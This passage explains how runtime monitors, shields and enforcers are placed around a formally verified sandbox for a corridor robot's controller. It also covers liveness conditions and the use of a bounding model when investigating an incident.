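requires that within five seconds of every rejected command the sandbox accept one again. If the software proposes full speed at 54,000 µm forever, the monitor raises an alarm after five seconds, and the program can turn the robot around or call an operator. A controller that only ever proposes to stop satisfies the formula, so engineers would add another one, for example that the robot must reach the end of the corridor within a minute.

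An alarm from any of these monitors can stop the robot without a new safety proof, because the sandbox may use its fallback in any cycle.

A shield or an enforcer changes commands, so it belongs before the proved check. The shield can use a detailed simulation, such as one with a slippery floor, to choose among actions, and the proved check still tests the final command. For the corridor robot, both permit stopping, so some action always remains. In traffic, a shield against rear-end collisions might forbid braking when the proved check accepts nothing else. Engineers then have to prove that the two sets of permitted actions always overlap.

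An enforcer that inserts commands between cycles has to come after the check, because its commands do not pass through the sandbox. It should therefore insert only stops. If it could insert "cruise", as in the car example, the robot might carry out a command that the controller monitor never checked.

The bounding model is most useful after an incident, when investigators have an incomplete log and need to know whether the robot could have touched something between two entries. VeriPhy's loop can't use the model's ability to skip measurements, because it counts any cycle longer than ε as a violation, even if the robot is far from any obstacle.
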